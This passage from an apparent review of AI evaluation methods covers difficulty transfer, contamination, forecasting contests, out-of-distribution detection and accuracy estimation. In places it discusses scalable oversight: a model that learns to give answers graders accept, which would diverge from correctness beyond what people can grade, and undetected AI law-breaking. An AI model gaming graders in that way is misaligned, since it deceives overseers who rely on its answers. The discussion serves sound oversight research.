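Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, found much weaker transfer. They defined difficulty by how models perform, using a formula from educational testing. The probability that model j answers question i correctly is

P = 1/(1 + e^−(θ_j − β_i)),

where θ_j is the model's ability and β_i the question's difficulty. When the two are equal, the chance is 50%. When the question is two units harder than the model is able, it is 12%. The team estimated both sets of numbers from the published results of more than 4,000 models on each of six datasets, then divided each dataset into ten equal bins from easiest to hardest.

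The researchers fine-tuned a model on one of ten difficulty bins at a time and tested it on the other nine. Gains were largest in the neighbouring bins and shrank as the gap in difficulty grew, and some scores fell below the original model's. On MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, training on the easiest bin helped with other easy questions but not with the harder half. Transfer from hard questions to easy ones was also poor. On one set of reasoning tasks, models trained on the hardest bins got worse at easy questions, so a high score on a very hard benchmark does not guarantee good answers to simple questions.

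Part of the disagreement is about what counts as hard. Kordi and colleagues found that school grade, question length and similar human measures mostly had little relation to difficulty for models. A set of questions that people find hard can therefore contain many that are easy for a model, which would make transfer look better than it is. But an overseer runs out of verified answers where people can no longer grade, regardless of where models begin to fail. Human difficulty is therefore the right basis for an overseer's blocks, even though those blocks differ less in how hard they are for the model.

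The two teams also used different measures. Hase and colleagues divided the gain from easy training by the gain from hard training, so their ratio can be high even when neither kind of training helps much. Kordi and colleagues reported the change from the untuned model and left out the results for training and testing on the same bin, so their figures don't show how much of the possible gain was lost.

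The training method may explain more of it. Kordi and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning, adjusting all of a model's parameters so that it imitated correct answers. Hase and colleagues got their main results by putting examples in the prompt, which leaves the model unchanged. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026), models trained on simpler versions of a task improved on more complex versions under every method except plain supervised fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning worked best. *Limits of Difficulty Scaling* (2026) also used reinforcement learning, on the same kind of competition problems as Sun and colleagues. A small model trained on difficulty levels 1 to 3 solved 29.0% of level 4 problems, compared with 12.5% when trained on all five levels.

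That last result covers a jump of only one difficulty level. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) tested a wider range and found that models trained only on very easy or only on very hard maths generally did worse than those trained on a mixture. Transfer to slightly harder questions looks common, especially with reinforcement learning, but the evidence for transfer to far harder ones is much weaker.

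A model can also pass a difficulty test and fail on another dimension. When *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* kept the procedure the same but presented it in a different form, the benefit of training was close to zero or negative.

### Questions written after training

A language model's training data may contain the test questions or close copies of them, which researchers call contamination. Contamination inflates scores much as a random split does in a clustered forest survey. If a model can work out 60% of the answers and has memorised a random fifth of the test, it will score 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 100% = 68%.

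If a model had memorised the answers to hard questions, its results would look exactly like easy-to-hard generalisation. Hase and colleagues could not rule this out because they had no way to check the models' training data. Kordi and colleagues hope that comparing bins with one another reduces the problem, but say that removing it would require test questions collected after every model in the study had finished training.

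*Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) comes closer to a proper time split, because four of its six test benchmarks came out after the team had collected its training data. The team used reinforcement learning to train Kimi K2.7 Code, a programming model, on 1,700 tasks. The model improved on all six benchmarks, by between 4.7 and 20.0 percentage points. One benchmark consists of software projects that take hours, longer than any of the training tasks. The model completed 1 of its 20 projects before training and 5 after. The researchers also compared the model's work before and after training, and found only changes in behaviour that the training tasks and rewards favoured. The gains therefore show transfer to new tasks that call for similar habits.

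A recently released benchmark can still contain old material. One of the four later benchmarks is a revision of an earlier version. An exam written this month can ask about a theorem from 2019, and a model that has read the proof is recalling it. The model's cut-off date can also be misleading if the developer fine-tuned the model on newer material or if it can search the web during the test.

### Forecasts as a test

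Forecasting avoids the problem because the answer does not exist when the model replies. A forecast also gets a definite grade once the event happens or doesn't, unlike many answers to the Stack Exchange questions.

A single outcome is weak evidence of a forecast's quality, since an event with a true chance of 70% will fail to happen three times in ten. Organisers therefore average scores over many questions. The forecasting platform Metaculus runs a contest called FutureEval, which compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems, or bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bot team's average score per question against the professionals. A negative number means the professionals were ahead.

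| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The latest result, published on 1 December 2026, is a statistical tie. If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 94% of the time. The tie holds only for the best systems; a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. In the individual rankings, four of the ten professionals finished ahead of every bot.

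In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The human forecasts date from 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable with time.

Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes. On those questions, one AI system ranked above the superforecasters. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that nobody has established whether the leading systems forecast independently or mainly combine market prices. Good Judgment sells forecasts made by people, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is a good one. Scoring the market price as if it were a forecaster would be the equivalent of the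 coordinates-only model for the African forests. A system that does no better than the price may still be useful, but its score is not evidence of how well it forecasts questions that have no market.

Contest organisers also have to choose questions that will resolve clearly and fairly soon. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, accepts that AI now equals or beats top human forecasters on traditional questions and asks how its performance declines on other kinds. One kind is the conditional forecast, such as how a particular party's victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Even if the party wins, nobody can observe what would have followed a loss, so the effect of the victory stays unknown. A good record on questions that resolve next quarter therefore doesn't validate conditional forecasts.

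### From checkable tasks to uncheckable ones

The last dimension in the table of splits is the source of the answer. Much recent training uses reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's final answers and rewards correct ones. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, notes that the evidence for rewards that need little human labour comes mostly from maths and code, where answers are easy to check. It is harder to establish whether the benefits extend to questions that no program can check.

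Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, used several methods to train one model on maths alone, then tested it on tasks such as answering questions in a conversation and following instructions. The model averaged 45.7% on these tasks before training. Reinforcement learning raised this to 53.2%, while two versions of supervised fine-tuning on another model's worked solutions lowered it to 21.1% and 29.0%. Training on maths can therefore improve or seriously harm performance on other tasks, depending on the method. But all the test tasks had answer keys, so the experiment shows transfer from one checkable subject to others.

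Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) went further in *Where and What to Reward?* and tested open-ended conversation. They trained copies of a small model on 5,000 prompts each, changing only the prompts and the source of the reward. In one version, a program checked answers to maths problems. In another, the prompts were ordinary chat requests, and a reward model (a separate model trained to predict which responses people prefer) scored the replies.

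| Training | Maths test (% correct) | AlpacaEval (% of comparisons won) | Arena-Hard (% of comparisons won) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Maths, checked by a program | 79.8 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Chat, scored by a reward model | 79.2 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard compare a model's responses to open-ended requests with those of a reference model. Maths training improved both scores considerably. It recovered 45% of the possible gain on AlpacaEval and 71% on Arena-Hard, calculated with the SGR formula using chat training in place of hard training. More checkable data did not close the gap. Another team's model, trained on 46 times as many prompts from many subjects, got almost the same conversation scores as the one trained on maths.

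These gains on uncheckable questions are hard to interpret as gains in truthfulness, because another AI model judged the conversations and the gains reflect what it prefers. A response can win by being clearer or more complete without being more accurate, or despite an error the judge misses.

*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) used maths problems whose answers are known but hard for a simple program to check. Training on easily checked problems with such a program gave a score of 39.63. Training on the harder-to-check problems gave 43.41 with a language model as the judge, but only 35.67 with the program, because its rewards were less accurate. Training with a fallible judge on harder-to-check problems therefore worked better than training with a reliable program on easily checked ones, at least where researchers could confirm the result against known answers.

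### Undisclosed data and ungradeable questions

Developers of leading models rarely publish their training data, which weakens every split except those by time. In the invented example, the publisher held tax law out of the fine-tuning, but the underlying model had probably been trained on thousands of pages about it, which would have raised the 52% score. The model would lack this advantage on a subject that people have barely written about, and its accuracy there could be lower than in any of the five fields. Hase and colleagues recommend test questions that are private or were written after the training data ended.

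Somebody still has to be able to grade fresh questions. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not extend to questions for which almost no amount of human effort produces reliable answers, such as unsolved scientific problems. Suppose questions come in ten levels and people can grade the first seven. A developer can train on levels 1 to 4, test on levels 5 to 7 and find that accuracy holds up. The step from level 7 to level 10 is just as long, but it goes beyond what people can grade. Up to level 7, graders catch mistakes, so a model that has learned to give correct answers will behave like one that has learned to give answers graders accept. Above level 7 the two can behave differently, and no test on the first seven levels can distinguish them.

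Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested some of the ways this could go wrong. They trained a simple classifier on a model's internal activity, using easy statements about which of two numbers is larger, then had it judge harder material and compared it with methods that use no labels. Some of their datasets contained a feature more conspicuous than truth, such as the political leaning of a statement, and others mixed maths solutions with political opinions that have no correct answer. No method did well on all the challenges, and many assigned at least as much confidence to the opinions as to the maths. The researchers could see these failures because they had built the datasets and knew the labels. They warn that in a real application, such as detecting an AI system that breaks the law in ways people would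 not notice, the same failure could stay hidden until it caused a catastrophe.

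## Measuring the novelty of an AI claim

A blocked test gives the average accuracy for a held-out subject or difficulty level, but an overseer often has to judge a single answer. Ecologists can judge a single map cell with MESS or the area of applicability, because every cell has temperature and rainfall values to compare with the records. A question typed into a language model has no such measurements. Researchers have tried several substitutes, mostly called out-of-distribution detection, which means spotting inputs from a different source than the training data.

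### New questions, new claims and new reasoning

A toad model scores every place on the same scale, so only its input can be new. A language model can also make a claim nobody has made before, or reach a claim by an argument nobody has used. These kinds of novelty don't determine whether a person can check the answer.

A novelty score does not measure whether a claim can be checked. Probably nobody has ever asked for the product of 48,317 and 90,226, but any calculator can check the answer. Thousands of books discuss why the Western Roman Empire fell, and most of the possible answers are familiar. A novelty score would not flag any of them, although no record or experiment can show which one is right.

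A new claim can be easy to check too. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) mentions a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that the mathematician Levent Alpöge found with Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 and posted in July 2026. According to the conjecture, a map built from polynomials can be reversed by another such map if a certain determinant, calculated from the first map's derivatives, is a nonzero constant. To confirm a counterexample, a checker calculates the determinant and shows that the map sends two different points to the same place. This takes a little algebra, although mathematicians had failed for decades to find such a map.

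New reasoning can lead to an old conclusion, as in a new proof of Pythagoras's theorem. The conclusion is right even if the proof contains a mistake, so an overseer who checks only the conclusion will miss the mistake. The mistake matters if someone later applies the same argument to a problem whose answer nobody knows. Reasoning may also combine familiar steps in a new way, just as a hot, wet site combines familiar conditions in a new way if earlier sites in a survey were either hot and dry or cool and wet.

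### Substitutes for temperature and rainfall

At each layer, a language model computes a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each token (a word or part of a word) it processes. In the table, h is the hidden state of the new text, and μ and Σ are the average and the covariance matrix of the hidden states in a reference set. T is the number of tokens in the answer, and p_t is the probability the model gave to token t.

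| Measure | Formula | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ) | Hidden states and a reference set |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | smallest distance from h to any reference hidden state | The same, with every reference state stored |
| Perplexity, a measure of likelihood | exp(−(1/T) Σ log p_t), summed over the tokens | The model's token probabilities |
| Similarity to training items | highest similarity to any training item | The full training set and a suitable measure of similarity |
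| Subject frequency | number of times the subject appears in the training data | Searchable training data |

The two distances work as they do on a map, except that hidden states can have thousands of variables, and nobody chose those variables for their relevance. *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (2025) points out that developers of closed models do not expose hidden states.

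Perplexity requires no reference set. If a model gives each token of an answer a probability of 0.5, the perplexity is 2. But a false statement in ordinary words can have a lower perplexity than a true one that contains an unusual name.

How similar two texts are depends on which features are compared. "Is 7,919 a prime number?" and "Is 7,917 a prime number?" differ by one digit, but only 7,919 is prime. If similarity were scored by wording, either question would count as good support for the other.

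Counting how often a subject appears is similar to measuring local data density, which Schumacher and colleagues used for maps. *RPDR* (2026) classes a factual question as long-tail if its subject appears less often than a chosen threshold. *PretrainRL* (2026) describes why models get such questions wrong. Suppose a famous opera's composer is named hundreds of times in the training data and an obscure opera's composer only once. The model can then learn to give the famous name after "was composed by", whatever the title. Whether it makes this error depends on how common the competing fact is as well as how rare the correct one is.

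*Parametric Knowledge is Not All You Need* (2026) counts the training documents that contain all of a question's keywords. Its system also finds a relevant training document and gives it to the model with the question, which considerably reduced the problem with rare facts. But a keyword count is little help in judging a claim that appears in no training document, because the count is zero whether the claim is true or false.

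### Proteins, where the distance can be computed

The clearest evidence that novelty predicts error in a large AI model comes from biochemistry. Drug designers want to know how a small molecule, called a ligand, sits in a protein. Cofolding models predict the protein's shape and the ligand's position together. They learn from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of measured structures, so researchers can compare every new case with every training case.

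In *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026) built the Runs N' Poses benchmark from 2,600 structures released after 30 September 2021. They used it to test four models trained on data up to that date: AlphaFold3, Chai-1, Protenix and Boltz-1.

The similarity score is the product of two quantities: how much two ligands overlap in volume and chemical features when laid on top of each other, and the share of the protein's binding pocket that lines up with the pocket in the training structure. If the ligands overlap by 80% and the pockets by 50%, the score is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, or 40 on a scale from 0 to 100. Each test case is assigned its score against the most similar training structure.

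A prediction counted as a success if the ligand's typical position error was below 2 ångströms (0.2 nanometres) and the distances between ligand and protein were mostly right. For all four models, the success rate rose with similarity to the training data. The trend remained when the team judged success by ligand position alone, and when they kept only one case from each cluster of similar structures.

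Unfamiliar cases might be harder, so the team tried a conventional docking program, which uses physics to fit the ligand. Given the protein in its correct final shape, the program did about equally well at every level of similarity. This makes difficulty an unlikely explanation for the trend, although the comparison with the cofolding models isn't fair because nobody has that shape in advance.

Another comparison serves the same purpose as the coordinates-only model in the African forests. The team took the ligand's position from the closest training structure, fitted the new molecule to it and made small adjustments. For familiar cases, this method came quite close to AlphaFold3's performance, especially when the team judged only the ligand's position. The team gave the method an advantage by using the correct answer to choose which training structure to copy. Even so, a high success rate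 on familiar cases is weak evidence that a model has learned how molecules bind.

Boltz-2's training set ended in June 2023 and included more than 25,000 additional archive entries. More test cases therefore had a close match in its training data, but it did not seem to do better than Boltz-1 on the cases that were still unfamiliar.

Ordinary tests, which split structures by date, hide this because most new structures resemble old ones. About 75% of the ligands in the benchmark scored above 50 for similarity. Polaris' *Runs N' Poses*, a published version of the test set, has 2,073 cases, of which only 76 score below 20 and 477 score above 80. In PoseBusters, an older benchmark, 87% of the structures scored above 50.

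The choice of similarity score also mattered. Developers often treat a protein as new if it shares less than 40% of its sequence with any training protein, but it can still have the same fold and pocket as a training protein and hold its ligand in the same way. Checks for physical plausibility did not reveal the failures either. Among successful predictions, 67% passed in the less familiar half of the similarity scale and 72% in the more familiar half, a difference within the margin of error.

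Most successes at low similarity involved ligands with more than 100 close chemical relatives in the training data, such as the helper molecules that many proteins use. For these ligands, similarity to the nearest structure underestimated how much relevant data the model had.

Some later results are more favourable. *Large scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across 557 Mac1-ligand complexes* tested three models on one protein from the virus that causes COVID-19, and reported accurate positions for ligands unlike those in their training data. AlphaFold3 placed 94% of the ligands in the right part of the pocket, compared with 83% for a docking program. Because the study covered only one protein, it can't show how often the models would succeed in other pockets.

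In a blind contest on antiviral targets, several cofolding entries succeeded in more than 80% of cases. But *Evaluation of Physics-Based Pose Prediction and the Role of Receptor Flexibility* reports that a method based on the known positions of other ligands reached about 70%. Only the difference between these figures could reflect more than close matches in existing data.

### The objection that detectors measure the wrong thing

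Škrinjar and colleagues could define similarity by what matters for binding, but most out-of-distribution detectors use whatever features a model has learned. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that this can't work reliably. Distance-based detectors measure whether an input produces unusual features, and uncertainty-based detectors measure whether the model's prediction is split between labels. Neither shows whether the input comes from a different source than the training data.

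Researchers trained an image classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks, then used the Mahalanobis distance to detect pictures of dogs. The AUC was 0.537, barely better than chance. The classifier's training had never required it to tell dogs from cats, so it gave both nearly the same features.

To see how well any distance could separate familiar from unfamiliar images, the team trained a second classifier on the features of both, with the correct labels. Even with features from the largest model, its AUC on the harder sets was below 0.95, where 1 is perfect separation, and no distance calculated from the same features could reach 1 either.

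Other errors came from features that didn't help distinguish unfamiliar images from familiar ones. When the team used the unfamiliar images to choose the best features, the AUC rose by more than 10 points on average, but features chosen for one set of images made detection worse on others. The importance weights in the dissimilarity index have a similar weakness, because they reflect what mattered in the training data.

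Uncertainty did no better. The team set a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, then measured how many unfamiliar ones it also accepted. When they used the probability of the model's top label, the threshold accepted an average of 66.5% of unfamiliar images across 14 models and three image collections. They repeated the test with BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The threshold accepted about 95% of sentence pairs drawn from image captions and between 83% and 88% of pairs adapted from questions about Wikipedia.

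Models that estimate the likelihood p(x) of an input provide only part of what is needed to judge its novelty. The odds that x comes from a new source are proportional to p(x | new)/p(x), and these models estimate only the denominator. Li and colleagues imagine training data with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common overall, each dog breed is 100 times rarer than each cat breed. A likelihood score then rates every dog as more novel than every cat, which does not help detect an animal missing from the training data, such as a giraffe.

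Adding an "anything else" category to the classifier helped only when the category's training examples resembled later inputs. A model that learned the category from cups and skyscrapers recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar, but not hamsters and mice.

Part of this criticism matters less to an overseer, who wants to catch wrong answers and can tolerate a detector that misses harmless novelty. The image-caption pairs use the same three labels as BART's training data, so BART may classify many of them correctly. The criticism still applies when an input is both unfamiliar and misclassified. For example, another of the team's classifiers, trained only on cars and trucks, labelled dogs as trucks with high confidence.

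### Does distance predict errors in language models?

*Useful Features, Backward Scores* (Saghir, 2026) tested novelty scores on small language models with up to 4 billion parameters. One score separated spam from ordinary text messages with an AUC of 0.919. When Saghir compared only messages of similar length, the AUC fell to 0.530. The score had mostly measured message length, though matching by length also changed which messages were in the test.

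After controlling for length, a classifier trained on labelled examples recognised hate speech from nine features of the hidden states with an AUC of 0.644. Distance from ordinary text, measured with the same features, had an AUC of 0.444, so it tended to rank hate speech as more ordinary than ordinary text.

An unusual group can have a lower average squared distance from a reference point than ordinary texts if it is more tightly clustered. With one feature, this average is the squared distance from the reference point to the group's centre plus the squared spread around that centre. If ordinary texts are centred on the reference point with a spread of 3, their average is 0 + 9 = 9. If hateful texts are centred 2 units away with a spread of 1, their average is 4 + 1 = 5.

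Saghir found the same reversal in tests on toxic comments and ironic tweets, but not in tests on spam or attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. In ten older evaluations, the score beat chance in five and was inconclusive in the other five. Equalising the spreads improved the result for hate speech but made it worse for spam, so no single correction worked in every case.

These experiments concern kinds of text rather than truth. In *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models*, Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025) tested whether distance predicts bad answers, using eleven datasets and two models with 8 and 9 billion parameters. Their measure, the prediction rejection ratio, is 1 if rejecting answers by their score removes them in perfect order from worst to best, and 0 if it does no better than rejecting them at random.

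The Mahalanobis distance of a whole answer scored around or below zero on most datasets. The team improved the score by calculating a distance for each token before averaging, and by fitting the centre and covariance only to answers that had met a standard of correctness. The second change replaces distance from typical output with distance from the verified region, and it raised the ratio by 0.2 to 0.3 on two datasets.

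They then trained a regression that combines the distances from all layers with the answer's probability, and tested it by leaving out one dataset at a time. The table shows the rejection ratio for the 8-billion-parameter model.

| Test questions | Trained on the same dataset | Trained on other datasets | Answer probability alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions (MedQUAD) | 0.575 | 0.304 | 0.356 |
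| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.353 | 0.122 | 0.277 |
| Science reading (SciQ) | 0.542 | 0.598 | 0.582 |
| Multiple-choice exams (MMLU) | 0.816 | 0.681 | 0.405 |

On the medical and misconception questions, adding distance to probability helped when the regression was fitted on similar questions, but otherwise the combined score did worse than probability alone. A different way of combining the two transferred better and had the best average rank in the held-out tests. Distance can therefore add information, but the right weight for it depends on the subject, and an overseer working outside the verified region has no graded answers for setting that weight.

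The team also checked individual claims in longer texts. The distance-based score had an AUC of 0.647 for finding false claims, compared with 0.716 for the best probability-based score. Combining the two gave an AUC of 0.750.

In *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026) address the lack of a reference set by calculating a stand-in for the training-data average from the language model's own weights. Averaging over all the training data is impractical, and a small sample could easily be biased. On commonsense questions, this score detected wrong answers with an AUC of 0.66, compared with 0.63 for perplexity. A second score, based on how close the model came to choosing a different token, reached 0.69. Both scores mainly measure uncertainty, so Li and colleagues would object to using them to detect novelty, but uncertainty is reasonable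 to measure when the aim is to find errors.

*Probabilistic distances-based hallucination detection in LLMs with RAG* (2025) compares the response's hidden states with those of the query instead of with training data. It found that using whole layers blurred the signal and that selected parts of each layer gave better results.

Several of these methods average over tokens, which can hide a single bad step. Suppose a model gives three tokens of an answer a probability of 0.9 and the fourth, a date, a probability of 0.1. The perplexity is about 1.9, slightly lower than for an answer in which every token has a probability of 0.5. MESS avoids this problem by keeping the lowest score instead of the average. A long argument needs a similar safeguard because one wrong step can invalidate it, but its least likely token is often just an unusual word choice.

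### True and false claims can be equally new

Even a perfect measure of novelty would not separate discoveries from fabrications, because neither appears in the training data. Uzunoglu and colleagues analyse this problem with a method I. J. Good published in 1953 for estimating how common different species are. If many species in a sample appear only once, the next animal sampled is quite likely to belong to a species not yet seen.

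For a language model, the equivalent is the monofact rate, the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data divided by the number of documents. If 1,000 documents state one fact each and 300 of those facts appear only once, about 30% of further documents should contain a new fact. Kalai and Vempala showed that a model whose probabilities match the real frequencies must then produce false statements at least roughly 30% of the time. Their proof assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, which almost rules out discoveries.

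Uzunoglu and colleagues instead assume a frontier of plausible candidates, each with a probability of being true between α and β. The expected number of discoveries per false claim on the frontier then lies between α/(1 − α) and β/(1 − β). If every candidate has between a 10% and a 20% chance of being true, the model will make, on average, between four and nine false claims for each discovery. It could raise the share of true claims by keeping to safer candidates, but its discoveries would be less ambitious.

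The team tested part of this by training models to propose chemical formulas with given properties. The training data came from a November 2024 version of a materials database, and the main test used formulas that first appeared in the September 2025 version. Training sets with more one-off combinations of elements led to more correct new formulas. In a separate test on unseen formulas from the 2024 version, these training sets also led to more false proposals.

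The test counted only exact matches, so a valid material that nobody had recorded would have counted as a failure. The team also says that α and β are hard to estimate in practice. An overseer would have to check some of a model's new claims to know what share of them are true.

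## Estimating accuracy from agreement and confidence

Checking a model's new claims takes expert time, so researchers have tried to estimate its accuracy from information they already have, such as its errors on verified cases, its confidence in each answer and the answers of other models. All these estimates depend on assumptions about how the new cases differ from the verified ones.

### Reweighting the verified errors

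Suppose a company has verified a model on 1,000 questions, 800 routine and 200 difficult. The model got 5% of the routine questions and 30% of the difficult ones wrong, for an overall error rate of 10%. But 60% of customers' questions are difficult, so the company should expect an error rate of 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 30% = 20%.

To write this in general, let p_s(x) be the share of input x in the verified data, p_t(x) its share in use and e(x) the chance of an error on it. The error rate in use is

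Σ p_t(x) e(x) = Σ p_s(x) × [p_t(x)/p_s(x)] × e(x).

The right-hand side is an average over the verified data, with each case weighted by p_t(x)/p_s(x). Here a routine question gets weight 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 and a difficult one 0.6/0.2 = 3. The calculation assumes that e(x) is the same under both distributions, which holds under covariate shift but not under concept shift.

Importance weighting divides by p_s(x), the probability of input x in the verified data, which is impossible if no such input occurs there. If a tenth of customers' questions concern a field that nobody has verified, their weight is 0.1/0, which is undefined. The model's error rate on them could be anything from 0 to 100%, so the overall error rate is uncertain by ten percentage points. Verifying more questions of the old kinds would not narrow that range. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data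 to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, therefore require every kind of input in the new data to occur in the old data too.

Having only a few such cases is nearly as bad, because a few large weights make the estimate noisy. *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) gives a common rule for the effective sample size, which is (Σw)²/Σw² for weights w. Under this rule, the company's 1,000 questions have an effective sample size of 500. If only 10 of them had been difficult, it would be about 28.

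Conformal prediction, a method that puts a range around each prediction, has the same limit. Suppose surveyors measure 99 forest plots and compare each measurement with a model's prediction. If the 90th smallest error is 40 tonnes per hectare, a range of 40 tonnes per hectare either side of a new prediction will contain the true value at least 90% of the time. This holds for any model, provided the new plot comes from the same source as the old ones. The 90% is an average over plots, so the range can be too narrow for a particular kind of forest.

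*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) extends the guarantee by giving each known error the weight p_t(x)/p_s(x). The new plot also has a weight, but its error is unknown, so the method must allow for an error of any size. If the 99 known plots have a total weight of 99 and the new one has a weight of 20, the new plot carries 20/119 of the total, or about 17%. The known errors cover only the other 83%, so no finite range can guarantee 90%, and the method returns every possible value, which is correct but useless. For a plot unlike any in the verified data, the ratio is infinite and the range is always unlimited.

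According to the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), the guarantee holds only if the ratio is known and the relation between inputs and answers hasn't changed. People usually have to estimate the ratio, for example by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. For a language model, that means estimating how common each kind of question is in two collections of text, which raises the same problem of choosing features as novelty scores do.

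### Two error rates from the same data

Even with plenty of overlap, data without correct answers can't show which kind of shift has occurred. Suppose a clinic's program diagnoses an infection in every patient with a cough. In the verified data, half the patients were infected, and 90% of the infected and 30% of the healthy patients had a cough. The program was wrong about 20% of all patients. Later the share of patients with a cough rises from 60% to 78%, and no test results are available yet.

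| What has changed | Patients infected | Program's error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors send more coughing patients, and a cough is as good a sign of infection as before | 61% | 22% |
| The infection is spreading, and it causes a cough as often as before | 80% | 14% |

The first explanation is covariate shift. The second is label shift, in which the mix of correct answers changes but the distribution of inputs for each answer stays the same. Both explanations fit everything the clinic can observe, but the error rate rises under one and falls under the other.

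Garg and colleagues proved that estimating accuracy on new inputs requires assumptions about the shift from the verified data. Even someone who knows everything about the verified data and the exact distribution of the new inputs can work out an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on those inputs only if the assumptions leave one possible relation between the inputs and the correct answers. If two relations remain possible, they give different answers for some input, and a classifier that gives one of those answers is right under one relation and wrong under the other. Estimating accuracy is therefore as hard in general as finding the best possible classifier. Several methods still estimate accuracy well on the shifts that usually occur.

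### Accuracy lines, agreement lines and confidence thresholds

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared the accuracy of many image classifiers on familiar data and on shifted data, such as satellite photographs or new versions of standard test sets. Models that were more accurate on the familiar data were also more accurate on the shifted data, and plotting one accuracy against the other often gave a nearly straight line. Researchers can use this line to estimate a model's accuracy on the shifted data from its accuracy on the familiar data, but drawing it requires correct answers for the shifted data.

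Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found a way to estimate accuracy on new data without knowing the correct answers for that data. They measured how often two neural networks gave the same answer, and plotted agreement on new data against agreement on familiar data. When accuracy on the new data was linearly related to accuracy on the familiar data, agreement was too, and the two lines had nearly the same slope and intercept.

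The lines are straight only after each percentage p has been converted to Φ⁻¹(p), the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area below it. The relation is then

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = a × Φ⁻¹(verified accuracy) + b,

where a and b come from the agreement line. For CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected version of a well-known image test, a was 0.857 and b was −0.205. A model with a verified accuracy of 90% has Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28, so the formula gives 0.857 × 1.28 − 0.205 = 0.89, which corresponds to an accuracy of 81.4%. The line fitted to the correct answers gives 80.6%.

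Garg and colleagues' method, average thresholded confidence, requires only one model. If a model gets 80% of the verified questions right, the user finds the confidence level that 80% of its verified answers exceed. If 65% of its answers to the new questions exceed the same level, its estimated accuracy on them is 65%. The model's confidence does not have to be accurate as a probability, but the share of answers above the threshold has to match the share of correct answers on the new data too.

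Baek and colleagues tested both methods. The last two columns give the average gap between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points.

| New data | R² of accuracy line | R² of agreement line | Gap using agreement | Gap using confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 images | 0.999 | 0.997 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| ImageNetV2 images | 0.997 | 0.993 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| Satellite photographs | 0.998 | 0.995 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
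| Wildlife camera photographs | 0.738 | 0.424 | 5.0 | 12.1 |
| Cancer tissue images | 0.263 | 0.226 | 5.5 | 11.9 |

On the tissue images, models with equal verified accuracy differed widely in accuracy on the new data. The agreement line also fit poorly, so a user without correct answers would have had a warning. None of the confidence-based methods in the comparison has a similar check. However, the agreement and accuracy lines matched only for neural networks. They differed for random forests, the usual tool in the mapping studies.

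### Where the estimates break down

Garg and colleagues found the largest errors on subgroups missing from the training data. For example, a classifier might learn "dog" from some breeds and have to recognise others. On a dataset of 17 categories of living things, the thresholded estimate was off by 4.2 points when the subgroups were familiar and by 11.4 when they were new. The estimate from averaging the model's confidence was off by 26.1 points on the new subgroups. On a set of 26 categories of objects, the thresholded estimate was off by 18.3 points.

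These estimators can also fail when classifiers learn the same shortcut. Several classifiers trained on the same pictures may learn to recognise cows by the grass behind them. Shown a cow on a beach, they would agree and all be wrong. *ODP-Bench* (2025), which compared such estimators, found that they failed when subgroups were defined by features with a strong but accidental link to the answer. Testing one category at a time removes that link, and agreement then ranked performance fairly well, with correlations between 0.68 and 0.92.

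The accuracy line can even slope downwards. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found real datasets on which models that did better on familiar data did worse on new data. On such datasets, someone who picks the model with the best verified score will miss the best one for the new data. A toad modeller who relies on cross-validated AUC might make this mistake.

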